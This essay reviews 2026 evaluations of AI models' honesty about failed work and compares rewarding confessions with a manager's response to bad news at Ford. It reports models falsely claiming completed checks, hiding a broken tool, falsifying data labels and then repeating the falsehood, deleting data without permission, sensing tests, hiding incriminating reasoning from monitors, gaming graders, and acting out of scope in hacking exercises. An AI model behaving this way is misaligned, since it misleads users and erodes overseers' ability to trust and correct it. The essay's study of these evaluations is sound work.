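GPT-5's successors seem to report failed work more honestly, at least when developers test them for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two such tests. In one, OpenAI gave models coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, for instance about completed actions or checks. At the highest reasoning setting, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made misleading claims four times as often as Astra. In the other, the task required a search tool that didn't work, and GPT-5.6 Sol's final message failed to say so ten times as often as Astra's.

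OpenAI later tested GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which are less capable than Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading claims about coding nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol, and failed to mention the broken search tool nearly 16 times as often. OpenAI had slightly changed the tests by then, so these ratios don't show that GPT-6 Sol is more honest than Astra. OpenAI ran the tests without the standard instructions its products include to discourage deception, and it warns that the rates don't match those in normal use.

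Apollo Research tested whether Astra would falsify data labels in a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another 20,000 runs, the instructions explained what harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. However, when Apollo asked follow-up questions after a falsification, Astra sometimes repeated the false claim or withheld a correction, so an agent that almost never makes a false report may still be unreliable at admitting one.

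Astra's everyday behaviour looks worse in a replay of real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each write a new one. Another model simulated the tools. A monitor flagged minor misbehaviour, which includes overstating confidence and claiming too much success, in 13.6 percent of Astra's endings and 19.5 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The kinds of flags that fell included deception and concealed uncertainty. Flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, fell from 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 34 for Astra.

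Astra often suspects that it is being tested, which makes all these numbers harder to trust. At the highest reasoning setting, it mentioned this in about half of Apollo's samples, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. In the replayed Codex tasks, such suspicion was much rarer, at 9.6 percent. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had voiced it, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags, so awareness of testing probably doesn't explain the whole improvement on these tasks.

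OpenAI also reports that Astra's chain of thought, which the monitor reads to judge misbehaviour, is less likely to contain incriminating information than its predecessor's. The monitor could therefore be missing some misbehaviour, which would explain part of the decline in flags. Barak and colleagues give this possibility as a reason to develop confessions, which in their experiments worked even when the model wrote no chain of thought.

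Progress was also uneven earlier in 2026. In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on the card for an earlier OpenAI model, the blogger thezvi noted large improvements in two relevant faults: presenting partial answers as complete and fabricating tool results. But overconfident answers had become more common, and on one comparison the changes roughly cancelled out. OpenAI thought false alarms might explain the apparent decline.

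Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has also reported gains. Another commentary by the same blogger, *Claude Opus 4.8*, finds that honesty improved in all areas, most of all when the model worked as an agent, but that the model became somewhat worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. The blogger guesses that Anthropic removed some training on such attacks because that training also taught dishonesty. If so, the company had to give up some resistance to attacks to make the model more honest.

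When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it said in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the model had achieved the best scores so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which puts Claude into simulated situations and grades what it does. According to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026), the audit has roughly 2,000 scenarios, and Opus 5.5 did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure. Anthropic also extended its alignment tests to impossible tasks, where an agent has to either admit failure or pretend to have succeeded, but says this testing still has limits.

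An overall audit score covers many kinds of behaviour, so it can't show how often Opus 5.5 claims to have finished work that it hasn't. Neither can the conclusion in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low, because a model could pose little such risk and still tell a programmer that it had run tests when it hadn't.

Nearly all of these results come from the companies that sell the models. Apollo is independent, but it had three days with Astra and could read the chain of thought on only two of those days.

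### How far the comparison with Ford holds

A grader can reward an AI agent for admitting a failure without changing the score for the work. Alan Mulally could hardly do this when Mark Fields showed the first red chart at Ford. He could decide not to punish Fields, but he couldn't forget the Edge's problems when he next judged Fields's performance. American aviation came closer to separating admissions from judgments of performance by having NASA, rather than the regulator, collect pilots' reports, though the regulator may still learn of the same event in another way.

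A developer can also commit to a rule more firmly than a boss can. Once the rule is in the training program, the grader applies it the same way to every admission, whereas a boss might be swayed by a bad quarter or a grudge. The developer can still change the program between training runs, and what it learns from confessions gives it a reason to do so.

The comparison is weakest when it comes to onlookers. Ford's other executives saw Fields return to his seat and could revise their own expectations. An agent in training doesn't see how the grader treated other attempts, because the eight attempts in a group normally run separately. But the attempts share a model, so when training rewards an admission in one, it makes admissions slightly more likely in every later attempt. The effect of a grader's response, good or bad, can therefore spread much further than that of a leader's response in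 a meeting of fifteen people.

Agents may nonetheless form expectations about graders, as managers do about bosses. OpenAI calls it metagaming when a model's chain of thought discusses how someone will grade or monitor it. It found that metagaming increased slightly over Astra's training, though the amount varied between datasets. On a set of extremely hard hacking problems, Astra's metagaming was largely about whether the task was intentionally impossible. A model that has learned to look for this could admit failure when it suspects the task was made impossible on purpose and bluff when it doesn't. Similarly, an executive might mark a harmless item red because the new boss expects some reds.

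Fields also received engineers and technical data, while a grader gives only a number. An agent has to get help from the user, who may not be there. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which it could attack targets outside the permitted scope. Astra tried to ask the user for permission to take certain actions 81 percent of the time. In 27 percent of cases, it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. An agent that reports a missing database at step 20 and gets an automatic reply faces the same choice between stopping and carrying on, although admitting failure is different from asking permission.
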